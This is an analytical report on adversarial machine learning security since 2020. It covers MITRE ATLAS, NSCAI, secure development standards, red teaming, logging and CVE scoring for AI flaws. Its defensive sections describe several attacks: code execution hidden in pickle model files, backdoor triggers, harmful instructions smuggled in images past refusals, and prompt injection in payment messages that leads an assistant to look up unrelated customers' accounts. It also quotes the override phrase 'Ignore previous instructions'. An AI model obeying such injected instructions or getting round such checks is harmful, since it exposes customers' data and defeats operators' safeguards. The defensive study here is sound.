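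ATLAS now also grades the evidence for each technique, and users can filter the matrix by grade. MITRE labels a technique "Feasible" if researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting, and uses "Demonstrated" and "Realized" for stronger evidence. In the July 2026 edition, reading a target company's conference papers to plan an attack is Feasible, while obtaining public datasets, models or other materials for an attack is Realized.

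This partly answers critics who thought that many of the cases in ATLAS posed little real risk, because readers can now hide anything that has worked only in research. But the grades are based on what has happened anywhere, so they don't show how likely an attack is at a particular company. A technique that attackers have used against a chatbot may be irrelevant to the bank's classifier. MITRE's labels for the type of system (predictive, generative or agentic AI) help, since the bank can look up only the techniques for predictive models.

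Siva Kumar and colleagues had hoped that analysts would find everything in one place, but this took much longer. ATLAS borrows heavily from ATT&CK, which has counterparts for all but two of its 16 tactics, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. But analysts still had to consult both catalogues. On 13 October 2026, MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes as adding "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques to the main matrix for corporate networks. The additions include prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents, according to the Japanese security news article *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026).

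That is close to what the 2020 study proposed more than six years earlier, although MITRE attributes the changes to recent activity by attackers and does not mention the study. The overlap is also partial, because some of the new material covers criminals who use AI as a tool, as in an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, rather than attacks on models.

MITRE and its partners have largely filled one of the twelve engineering gaps, the missing catalogue. Anyone can search ATLAS, propose additions and compare its entries with ATT&CK. Other projects use ATLAS as a reference. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP linked the ten risks on its 2026 list for language model applications to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK.

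The catalogue was supposed to make people more aware of the attacks, but the evidence that it did is weaker. Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed it because only five of 28 organizations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. In interviews that Mink and colleagues published in 2023, nearly half of 21 practitioners still did not know about the subject. A catalogue mainly helps people who already suspect they need one. Microsoft and MITRE also wrote theirs for security analysts, while most of the 21 practitioners were data scientists and engineers who built models.

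### Did the survey lead to the matrix?

The order of events suggests that the study led to the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's staff called for a catalogue of attacks in the study and helped build one later that year. But Siva Kumar and his colleagues may have already planned the catalogue and used the interviews to win support for it.

This is plausible because some of the same people were involved in both projects. The contributors listed in MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, the project's public repository, include five of the study's eight authors: Siva Kumar, Swann, Comissoneru, Xia and Goertzel. At least five people thanked in the study are also listed, among them Nicolas Papernot, a leading researcher on these attacks, and Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. Siva Kumar was the contact for questions about the draft and co-wrote Microsoft's announcement.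 Will Pearce, who had evaded Proofpoint's filter, is listed as a Microsoft contributor.

The draft also overlaps in content, since eight of the nine attacks in its opening table are on the 2019 list that the interviewees had chosen from.

The interviewees wanted guidance, but Siva Kumar and colleagues do not report that anyone suggested a searchable list of attacks, let alone one based on ATT&CK.

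The available dates don't show whether work on the matrix began before or after the study came out. Submissions for the workshop closed in January 2020, and the draft of the matrix is from 29 September. Eight months is enough time to start and draft such a project, but 13 organizations usually take a while to agree, so talks could have begun before the study came out. Neither Microsoft nor MITRE gave a starting date when they launched the matrix.

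MITRE gave its reasons for joining without mentioning the survey. Charles Clancy, its chief futurist, pointed to MITRE's experience with ATT&CK and with a programme for sharing aviation safety data. He argued that organizations would report real incidents only if they could trust a neutral party to collect the reports and protect their privacy. He thought people often overstated the risks of AI, and he repeated a power industry saying that squirrels are the most dangerous adversaries of the electric grid. His colleague Mikel Rodriguez was more worried, and compared AI to the internet of the late 1980s, when engineers concentrated on making it work and left security for later.

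The documents show that largely the same people at Microsoft carried out the study and worked on the matrix, and that they used the study to argue for the matrix. They do not show that the matrix depended on the interviews. If the researchers had already planned the matrix before the interviews, they would have had one more reason to notice unpreparedness, though this would not make the interviewees' answers false. The interviews may still have influenced the matrix's design, because many of the misunderstandings the researchers recorded came from security analysts, whom Microsoft named as its main audience.

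In its announcement, Microsoft also made the interviews sound more conclusive than they were. It wrote that security analysts "generally believe" the risk to machine learning is a futuristic concern. But the study quotes one analyst who said adversarial machine learning looked futuristic, and gives no count of how many others agreed.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. The Commission published its final report in March 2021. The first chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, lists attacks on AI systems as one of five AI-related threats to the United States, alongside propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks and biotechnology.

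The clearest case of the finding reaching US policy advice is its use by NSCAI, which argued that engineers had, with rare exceptions, treated the protection of AI systems as an afterthought. As evidence, NSCAI cited an estimate that less than 1% of AI research funding went to security. It then wrote that only three of 28 organizations had the right tools, crediting the figure to the Microsoft study in a footnote.

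The Commission relied on Microsoft's work for more than that one number. Four of the seven footnotes in its passage on attacks against AI cite the study, Microsoft's announcement or the case studies from the matrix. The Commission used the announcement to support its statement that attacks were already affecting commercial systems. Much of the evidence therefore came from one group of people, although a reader might take the separate footnotes for independent sources.

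Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was one of the commissioners. He may have pointed his colleagues to the study, but nothing in the chapter indicates this, and the Commission's staff could have found the published paper on their own. His membership is still relevant because Microsoft sells AI and security products to the government the Commission was advising.

NSCAI made three recommendations that resemble proposals in the study, but the connection is much better documented for the first than for the others:

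- **A threat framework.** NSCAI wanted every government agency to develop and apply a framework for attacks on machine learning, to help analysts with "detecting, responding to, and remediating" threats. Microsoft had used almost the same words about the matrix, and the Commission's footnote cites it as an existing effort of this type.
- **Dedicated red teams.** NSCAI called for teams that would try to break AI systems. Because few people had the expertise, it suggested that the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence consider building communities of specialists to serve the whole government. Siva Kumar and colleagues had also recommended red teams, but here the Commission points to a similar proposal from WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm.
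- **Secure development.** NSCAI said that agencies should follow a security development lifecycle for their AI systems, including those they bought. This was the study's central idea, but the recommendation is in a different part of the chapter, on personal data, and the footnote cites a survey of privacy attacks.

It is harder to establish whether agencies acted on this advice. NSCAI wanted every agency to apply a threat framework to its own systems. ATLAS gives them one, but its existence does not show that they do so. The 16 contributors that Cunningham and Dotter thank are all companies. This is not evidence that agencies ignored the advice, because they could use ATLAS without contributing to it and may have red teams that they do not advertise.

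Later documents on the same subject also can't be attributed to the study just because they followed it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Stanford published a report on adversarial machine learning in 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued an edition of its taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, in 2025, and European bodies have issued their own guidance. Both NIST and the European Union had started work in this area before Siva Kumar and colleagues published their study.

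### How the number changed in retelling

The finding changed slightly almost every time someone repeated it, beginning within the study itself.

| Source | Number | Who | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study, results | 22 of 25 | Organizations that gave a usable answer | Lacked the right tools |
| Study, introduction | 25 of 28 | Organizations | Lacked the right tools |
| Draft of the matrix, September 2020 | 25 of 28 | Organizations | Did not know how to secure their systems |
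| Microsoft's announcement, October 2020 | 25 of 28 | Businesses | Lacked the right tools |
| NSCAI's report, March 2021 | 3 of 28 | Organizations | Had the right tools |

Both Microsoft documents repeated the introduction's figure, which wrongly includes the three government bodies that gave no usable answer. The September draft also described a lack of tools as a lack of knowledge, which is a different problem. The bank's security team might know that it should check new payments for poisoning but have no software to do so, or it might have the software but not know how to use it.

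In October, Microsoft returned to the original claim about tools but called the organizations "businesses." In the same paragraph, it wrote that it had spoken to governments and non-profits, so the wording was probably careless rather than meant to mislead.

NSCAI reversed the figure, and its number could have come from either the paper's introduction or its results. Subtracting the introduction's 25 from 28 gives three. In the results, three organizations also answered "yes" when asked whether they secured their machine learning systems, and NSCAI's footnote cites the paper's second page, where the results appear. If NSCAI took its number from there, it was right that three of the 28 had said yes.

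But NSCAI presented these organizations' self-reports as a fact about their defences. The three may have overestimated their protection, and some of the others may have underestimated theirs. The word "only" could also lead readers to assume that the remaining 25 were unprepared, which repeats the error in the introduction.

That error matters more here than in Microsoft's announcement, because the Commission was writing about the government, and at most one government body had given Microsoft a usable answer. The Commission separately claimed, without giving a source, that there had been no uniform effort to protect AI across the national security agencies.

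All of these versions keep the broad message that most of the organizations considered themselves poorly equipped, but the changes make the evidence look firmer and more general than it was. All omit that the 28 organizations were not a representative sample. Readers of the Commission's report would have to look up the footnote to learn that the organizations were mostly in security-sensitive fields, or that Microsoft had conducted the interviews.

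The September draft contained a more serious error in a second statistic. It cited a Gartner prediction that through 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples, but the prediction was about 30% of all "AI cyberattacks". Omitting "AI" turned a forecast about a small, specialized category into a claim about nearly a third of all hacking, including phishing and ransomware. Microsoft's October announcement used the correct wording but still gave the wrong number of unprepared organizations.

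## Developing, testing and monitoring machine learning systems: the gaps since 2020

A developer can learn from ATLAS that a fraud ring might poison a bank's payment records, but still has to write the code that checks new payments, test each retrained classifier and notice an attack when it starts. Seven of the twelve gaps that Siva Kumar and colleagues listed in 2020 concern this work: secure coding guidance, static and dynamic analysis, logging, detection, automated tests before release, red teaming, and centres where outsiders can inspect a product.

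### Secure coding: from too little guidance to too much

Programmers in 2020 could look up rules for writing secure Python, Java or C, and the best of these rules took account of context. Siva Kumar and colleagues give the example of an outdated Windows function for producing random numbers, which is too weak for protecting a shared secret but good enough for numbering a computer's running programs. They wanted similar guidance for machine learning, graded by how much harm a mistake could do, with examples of good and bad code.

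Developers now have plenty of guidance. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 7,741 recommendations in 52 documents on AI, which they condensed to 258. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) write in *Operationalizing AI Guidance* that such documents overlap, sometimes conflict, and often set goals without explaining how to reach them. They see a "large gap" between the recommendations and what organizations do. Much of the advice is about governance, privacy or safety, so developers first have to find the parts on security.

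NIST, the US standards institute, already had a general framework for secure software, which covers much the same ground as the SDL. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, adapted it to AI. Of the 48 tasks in their version, only six are new:

- monitor development environments for suspicious activity;
- protect training and test data from tampering;
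- protect the model's weights;
- analyse data for signs of poisoning before training on it;
- record where the data came from, and which data have no known origin;
- include adversarial examples in the training and test data.

The other 42 are ordinary security tasks, most with added notes on AI. This supports the 2020 study's argument that engineers could extend the SDL to machine learning without starting again. Booth and colleagues also address the old assumption that the cloud provider takes care of security, suggesting that a customer sign an agreement with its suppliers naming the party responsible for each task.

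Their guide covers generative AI and very large general-purpose models, so the bank could apply it directly to a language model that summarizes payments, but to its fraud classifier only by analogy. It does not cover deploying or operating AI systems, and it describes what developers should do but not how to do it. NIST was considering one-sentence implementation examples for a later edition, but these would still be less detailed than the code samples that Microsoft's researchers had asked for.

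### The British code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. The government consulted on the plan in summer 2024 and reports that 80% of respondents endorsed it. It wrote the code as a draft for ETSI, a European standards body. In April, less than three months after the code came out, ETSI (2025) published a technical specification with the same number of principles. It adopted a full European standard in December. The wording changed so little that ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) still refers in one definition to "the voluntary Code".

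Standards writers use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and the difference matters for several of the gaps:

| Gap | NIST's guide, 2024 | European standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure coding | Extend coding rules to AI | Shall train developers in secure coding for AI |
| Static analysis | Scan all models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors | Shall assess the risks of outside components; nothing on scanning |
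| Automated tests | Consider automating tests in the release pipeline | Shall test before release; nothing on automation |
| Red teaming | One of several suggested forms of testing | Should use independent security testers |
| Logging | Log all of a model's inputs and outputs | Shall log system and user actions |
| Detection | Analyse inputs and outputs for security problems | Should analyse logs for anomalies |
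| Inspection centres | Nothing | Nothing |

The European standard is broader than NIST's guide. It applies to AI systems in general and covers their operation, so the bank could use it for the fraud classifier too. It also requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which no one can fully do. ETSI does not say how strong an attack a system has to withstand, and concedes elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organization applies.

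None of these documents binds a private company by itself. NIST's guide is voluntary for non-government bodies, and the UK government defines "shall" as a requirement of a voluntary code. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it, but a national standard is not a law. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation to which the standard belongs. Contracts may give the standard more force. ETSI says a company working with an outside provider should make sure the provider follows it, and a large customer could insist on that.

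### Microsoft revises the SDL

In February, Microsoft (2026) announced an expanded SDL for AI. Its main argument is that conventional software has clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted elements, whereas an AI system mixes instructions, documents, tools and stored memory, any of which can let in harmful content. Microsoft also writes that teams now change models and tools faster than traditional reviews can keep up.

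The company says that training data and weights need as much protection as source code, and gives the example of a model that decides who may log in. If an attacker poisons the model to accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle, anyone with the picture can log in.

The new material covers six areas: threat modelling, observability (seeing what a running system does), protection of an AI system's memory, agent identity and permissions, model publishing, and safe shutdown. Memory and agent identity matter for assistants built on language models, but hardly for a fraud classifier. The announcement contains little that an engineer could apply directly, though Microsoft promised practical guidance on each area "in the coming months". The SDL for AI is for Microsoft's own teams, and the company can encourage others to adopt something similar, as it does, but can't require it.

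In April 2026, researchers at one session of a National Academies meeting in Washington were still discussing how established practices, including secure development lifecycles, "can be translated to AI systems" (*Securing AI Systems*, 2026). Microsoft's eight authors had put nearly the same question to researchers in 2020.

### What European law will require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further than the voluntary documents. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several types of attack:

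- poisoning of the training data;
- poisoning of pretrained components that the developer builds on;
- adversarial examples;
- attacks on confidentiality, a term broad enough for model inversion and membership inference.

The article also mentions flaws in the model itself. It sets no numerical threshold and only requires measures to suit the circumstances and risks. A provider could therefore argue that poisoning is too unlikely to justify an expensive defence, as many practitioners did in the surveys of 2021 to 2023, but would have to make that argument to a regulator.

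These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force a few days before the first of the original dates, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

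The Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Article 15 would therefore apply to a model the bank uses to decide who gets a loan, but probably not to its fraud classifier, although criminals have at least as much reason to attack the classifier.

### Static analysis: scanning the model file

A static analysis tool uses source code to map the paths a program can take, then searches the map for patterns that break a rule, such as unchecked text from a web form reaching a database. Dynamic analysis examines the program's behavior as it runs. In 2020, machine learning developers had a few dynamic tools, which tested whether a trained model gave wrong answers when attacked. Siva Kumar and colleagues called ready-made static analysis for machine learning "less explored" and hoped for tools that would warn developers about weaknesses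 as they typed.

A different type of static analysis, which examines the finished model file instead of the source code, has since proved useful. Suppose the bank downloads a free language model to summarize payment messages. Many model files use a Python format called pickle, which stores a model as a list of steps for rebuilding it in memory. Those steps can call almost any function on the computer, including one that runs a system command, so the bank could run a stranger's code just by loading the file.

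A scanner deals with this as follows:

1. It reads the steps in the file without carrying them out.
2. It lists every function that the steps would call.
3. It compares the list with functions that a model has no reason to use, such as those that open a network connection or start another program.
4. It blocks the file or alerts someone if it finds a match.

This works because the malicious part is ordinary code, but the protection is limited for the same reason. A scanner with a list of forbidden functions will miss an attack that uses an unlisted function with the same effect. A list of permitted functions is stricter but may block harmless models. The bank could avoid most of the problem by accepting only file formats that hold nothing but numbers. Booth and colleagues suggest considering safer formats but give the task low priority.

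Neither approach protects against a backdoor planted through training data, because the backdoor is in the weights, and poisoned weights are numbers like any others. Booth and colleagues recommend scanning models for both malware and backdoors, but backdoors are much harder to find. Testing every possible trigger is impractical even when triggers are short. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

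A backdoor scanner therefore has to look for indirect signs. Microsoft's *AI and agents* page announces a scanner for open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. The company describes it as practical and "designed to detect backdoored models at scale". A bank that rents a model through a provider's interface does not have the weights to scan and must rely on the provider's checks.

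### Automated tests before release

When a programmer submits a change to ordinary software, automated programs typically build, test and release the new version, with security checks along the way. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted this process to include attacks on models, so that engineers would not have to learn a separate one. Tools for this now exist, including two from Microsoft. Counterfit attacks many types of model, and PyRIT attacks generative AI.

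The bank could use such a test against the fraud ring whose 35 large night-time payments lowered the classifier's score for similar payments from 75% to 40%. Before each release, an automatic test could run a fixed set of old fraudulent payments through the new version and stop the release if any group's score had fallen sharply. This could work even if nobody knew the data had been poisoned, but only if the set included large night-time payments. The bank would therefore have to guess in advance which frauds an attacker might want to hide.

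This works only if the bank repeats the test after every change. Booth and colleagues recommend retesting whenever developers retrain a model or add a data source, and ETSI says developers should treat a major update as a new version. Customers of a cloud service have less control, because the provider may change the model at any time. ETSI recommends that developers offer these customers previews and numbered versions of their interfaces.

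Language models create another difficulty, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose that a hidden instruction in a payment message succeeds once in 200 attempts. The chance that a series of tests misses it is:

- with 20 attempts, 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90, or 90%;
- with 600 attempts, 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

A developer who wants reasonable confidence must run each attack hundreds of times, and those runs test only one wording of it. An attacker who can send thousands of payments may be satisfied with one success in 200. Automated tests are good at detecting old weaknesses that have returned, but passing them is little evidence that a system can withstand attacks nobody has thought of.

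### Red teaming: what Microsoft learned from 100 products

Red teams look for those attacks. In 2020 they were already standard for critical software, and Siva Kumar and colleagues note that the US government required its suppliers to do such testing. For machine learning, the 2020 paper named only Facebook's team, citing a paper on a collection of deepfake videos. That source is about recognizing fake videos, not attacking Facebook's own models. Microsoft now dates its own AI red team to 2018, so the 2020 paper may have understated the work of its authors' employer.

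In January 2025 that team described its work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, including Siva Kumar. They advise testers to start with what a product can do and where people use it, because the same model may be harmless as a writing aid but dangerous when it summarizes patients' records.

Most of their attacks were simple. In one case, a model that reads images refused a text request for harmful content but produced it when the team put the instructions in a picture. In another, the team tested a generative AI product that processed videos and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, which allowed a specially made file to make the service send requests to parts of the company's network that outsiders can't reach. The second weakness was a software bug of the kind that the original SDL was meant to catch, and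 a team that tested only the model would have missed it. Both cases fit the 2023 argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers rarely use gradients.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use PyRIT to try many more prompts than a person could type, but they still need people to judge the results, especially when the harm depends on culture, medical knowledge or a user's distress. Unlike benchmarks, which measure how often a model fails at known tasks, their red teaming looks for failures that nobody has listed yet. They expect to keep breaking and repairing a product for as long as it exists, aiming to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

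The paper offers useful advice from people with unusual experience, but it is a poor guide to how secure AI products are. It describes lessons and five case studies but doesn't report how many of the products had serious flaws. Some of the work also had little to do with security, such as the case studies on gender bias in generated images and on how a chatbot responds to someone in distress. The figure of "100 products" therefore shouldn't be read as 100 tests for poisoning or model theft.

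A red team also usually starts when much of the product is finished, which is late for finding poisoned data. If the bank's summarizing model had a backdoor, the team would have to guess the trigger to find it. Lipner and Howard's criticism that penetration testing comes too late applies here too.

The term "red teaming" has become looser. Siva Kumar and colleagues meant an independent team that attacks a system by any means possible. Booth and colleagues use the definition from the 2023 executive order that commissioned their guide: a structured effort to find flaws, often in a controlled environment and "in collaboration with developers of AI". Working with the developers can save time, but they may steer testers towards problems they already know about. Under this definition, a company could also describe an afternoon of testing awkward prompts as red teaming.

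### Logging and detection: what a security analyst can see

When a program starts on an office computer, the operating system can record the event and send it to the company's SIEM system. Analysts also share detection rules in common formats, the best known of which is Sigma, so one analyst's discovery can protect many companies. In 2020 machine learning systems, which Siva Kumar and colleagues called "illegible", gave analysts almost nothing to search.

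They proposed that a company carry out the attacks it fears most on its own system, check that each one leaves a trace in the logs, and send those records to its SIEM system. The bank, for instance, could copy its own fraud classifier through queries, then ask an analyst to find the theft in the records. If the log contains only the number of queries per hour, the analyst won't be able to distinguish 51 well-chosen queries from the day's payments.

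A company that follows current advice can record much more. Take an assistant that reads payment messages and can also look up accounts. For a single payment, the log might contain:

1. the payer's message, which includes a hidden instruction to look up other customers;
2. the assistant's requests to the account database, known as tool calls, for three accounts that have nothing to do with the payment;
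3. the data that the database sent back;
4. the summary that the assistant wrote for the fraud staff.

The summary may look normal, so an analyst would need the first two records to tell that an attack had happened and how it started. Such a log is also a risk because it collects customers' names, messages and account details in one place.

The European standard requires operators to keep logs but only recommends that they analyse them. A bank could therefore meet the requirement even if nobody read its logs until a customer complained.

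Writing an alert is hard partly because an attacker can phrase the same command in many ways, or in another language. A Sigma rule can look for something specific, such as a word processor that starts a command window. An analyst could write a rule for the phrase "Ignore previous instructions", which Microsoft uses as its example of a malicious command, but the rule would miss other wordings. Another model can classify messages by meaning instead of exact wording, but an attacker can try to fool that model too. Siva Kumar and colleagues had already cited a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

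False alarms are a second problem. Suppose the assistant reads 100,000 messages a day, five of them malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest:

- real attacks flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- harmless messages flagged: 99,995 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

A detector that sounds accurate can be useless when attacks are rare. The fraud staff would have to open more than 200 alerts to find each attack, and they would probably stop checking them within a few weeks.

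Some attacks can be detected only by looking at many records together. Each of the 51 queries used to copy a simple classifier looks like an ordinary payment. Anthropic could uncover the distillation campaigns against Claude because it saw the traffic of all its customers, whereas a bank that rents a model sees only its own traffic.

The classifier's normal behaviour also changes, because the bank retrains it every few weeks and customers spend differently in December than in February. An alert for sudden changes in scores would go off after retraining and when spending shifts, while an attacker who poisons the data slowly might never trigger it. ETSI recommends watching for gradual as well as sudden changes in a system's behaviour, but gives no method for telling an attack from a change in customers' spending.

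Alerts on tool calls look more promising. A request to the database has a fixed form, with an account number and a time, so the bank could write a simple rule that raises an alert if the assistant looks up an account that is neither the payer's nor the recipient's. The rule works whatever the hidden instruction was, and the bank could also block the request. The rule can't protect a system without tools, such as the fraud classifier, or detect a misleading summary from the assistant.

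### Letting outsiders inspect a model

The last of the seven gaps has attracted the least attention. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, and Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment, both run secure centres where visitors can examine source code, with diagnostic tools to check sensitive parts such as encryption. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought similar centres might one day vouch for the frameworks developers use to build models, the cloud services that run them, and the models inside phones and other devices.

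Visitors to such a centre could read a framework's code much as they read any other code. A model is harder to inspect because its behaviour depends on weights, which nobody can read like code. Booth and colleagues warn that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. Publishing the weights doesn't solve this, because outsiders get the same billions of numbers that the developer could not interpret.

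Siva Kumar and colleagues hoped that mathematical proof would help, and for a simple model it can. If the bank's fraud score is 5 + 0.02 × amount + 12 × night, and the bank blocks scores above 15, an inspector can prove that it will block every night-time payment, because each scores at least 17 whatever the amount. But in a common type of neural network, each unit can be either on or off, so a network with only 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider. Proof tools can rule out many of these at once, but the work grows quickly with the size of the network, and language models are much larger.

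Outsiders mostly have to rely on documents such as "model cards", in which developers can briefly describe what a model is for and how they trained it. Appel cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations. The usual templates do not cover security, so she proposes adding a section on it. A card would still contain only what the developer knows and is willing to disclose.

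ETSI also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The bank could use it to confirm that its downloaded model is the one the developer released. But the hash would still match if someone had backdoored the model by poisoning the developer's training data.

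## Recording, handling and repairing attacks: the gaps since 2020

The last four gaps in the 2020 study concern the work of incident responders, who have to find out what happened, limit the damage and repair the system when testing and monitoring fail. For ordinary software, they could look up a flaw in the CVE register, check its severity on the CVSS scale, follow a prepared plan, trace the cause and install a patch. Siva Kumar and colleagues gave the example of an Internet Explorer flaw, registered as CVE-2020-0674, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Attacks on models had no equivalent register or severity scale.

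### Two first entries in March 2020

When Microsoft announced the Threat Matrix in October 2020, it said that year had brought the first CVE for a machine learning component in a commercial system and the first warning about machine learning from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Microsoft gave no number for either, but its descriptions fit two documents from March 2020.

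The CVE is almost certainly CVE-2019-20634, which concerns Proofpoint's email filter. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, published on 30 March 2020, describes the attack that became a Threat Matrix case study. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists the severity as 3.7 (low) under CVSS version 3 and 4.3 (medium) under version 2.

The flaw fitted the register awkwardly. The record lists the affected versions as everything up to 8 September 2019, a date rather than a version number. NIST classified the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", which does not describe copying a model.

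CERT/CC had published its warning, note VU#425163, eleven days earlier. It covers neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. According to the note, an attacker can find adversarial examples for such a network that differ from the original input by less than some small amount. Finding them took from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time.

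The CERT/CC note names no vendor because the flaw is in the method, not in one company's product. Its CVSS score is 0 only because every field of the scoring form is blank. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data, but warned that this makes attacks harder without ruling them out.

Microsoft presented the Proofpoint record and the CERT/CC note as signs that attacks on machine learning were increasing. They are weak evidence for that, since the record describes work by researchers and the note describes a general weakness. They do show that security organizations had begun to record flaws in machine learning, though the record covered a single product and the note covered a large part of the field.

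### Why a trained model fits the register poorly

A typical CVE record describes a mistake in a program, the versions that contain it and the version that fixes it. A flaw in a trained model differs in three ways:

- **There may be no faulty line of code.** The bank's poisoned fraud classifier runs exactly as its programmers intended.
- **There may be no clear version.** The bank retrains its classifier every few weeks, and a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model creates a version that its original developer has never seen.
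- **The attack may not work every time.** A language model can follow a hidden instruction once and ignore it the next time.

Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, add that people often disagree about what counts as a flaw. For example, someone who wears sunglasses may defeat face recognition without attacking anything. Participants in the July 2022 workshop that led to the report nevertheless saw no need for a separate system, and wanted security staff and machine learning researchers to try extending CVE and CVSS to AI first. Siva Kumar helped organize the workshop, so the report is not an independent endorsement of his 2020 proposal.

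The current rules allow this. Organizations authorized to assign CVE numbers, many of them software suppliers, must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the latest version of which took effect on 25 August. The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They don't require a faulty line of code or an available fix, and they accept dates as well as version numbers. They also forbid deciding whether to assign a number solely on the ground that a product uses AI.

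Other rules exclude much of what the 2020 interviewees feared. A flaw in a product that was never publicly available should not receive a number, so the bank could not register one in a classifier it built for its own use. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method does not normally count as a vulnerability, which probably excludes many evasion attacks on fraud classifiers and spam filters. But products that someone has modified to be malicious may qualify, and these could include a model with a backdoor.

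The flaws are also hard to count. The CVE Program generally calls for a separate number for each vulnerability that a supplier can fix independently. If a thief finds 1,000 payments that fool the bank's classifier, the errors could have one cause or as many as 1,000. The program recommends using a single number when in doubt.

The people who assign CVE numbers have found it hard to decide which AI flaws should qualify. At the end of 2024, a working group of the CVE Program (2024) prepared a survey on the question. The results were "surprisingly mixed", according to minutes from the CVE Program (2025) the following month. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, covering prompt injection and flaws in the way programs load model files. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in the applications built on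 models rather than in the models themselves.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further, arguing that almost any model can be copied, fooled or made to reveal training data if users have unrestricted access, so a CVE for one model would only repeat what is true of almost all of them. It compares the model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query passed on by a careless application. NVIDIA argues that the CVE should name the application, because its developers can fix their mistake. The company makes one exception, for deliberately backdoored models, because users can identify and replace the affected file.

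The argument works for Proofpoint, because the CVE names the email product and the company could have stopped printing detailed scores in headers without changing its model. But NVIDIA develops models, so it would benefit from a rule that assigns most flaws to other people's applications. Its database comparison also fails for prompt injection. Programmers can reliably prevent the database attack by sending commands and user data separately. They have no equally reliable way to do this with a language model, so an application's developers may be left with a weakness they cannot remove.

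Prompt injection now has an entry in CWE, a public list of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. According to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024), a contributor from the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024. It gives analysts a better label than "Incorrect Comparison", but does not identify which products are affected. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, supply-chain flaws and attacks on models. He considers it unclear whether the CVE register is ready for attacks on models.

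According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, analysts who read about an attack ask, "Is my organization affected?" Even a number would answer only part of that question. An analyst can scan office computers for an old version of a browser. To check for a backdoored model, the bank would need a list of every model it uses and the models each was made from. Musser and colleagues found no standard way of tracking models and datasets in 2022.

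### How to score a flaw in a model

CVSS turns a set of judgements about an attack into a number. In version 3.1, an attack that works over a network, needs no login or action by the victim, and harms only confidentiality within the attacked system has this score:

score = 6.42 × *loss* + 8.22 × 0.85 × *complexity* × 0.85 × 0.85, rounded up to one decimal place

The analyst chooses 0.22 for a limited loss or 0.56 for a serious one, and 0.44 for a complicated attack or 0.77 for a simple one. Suppose someone copies a model through a public website. Depending on these two choices, the score could be any of the following:

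| | Limited loss | Serious loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated attack | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Simple attack | 5.3 | 7.5 |

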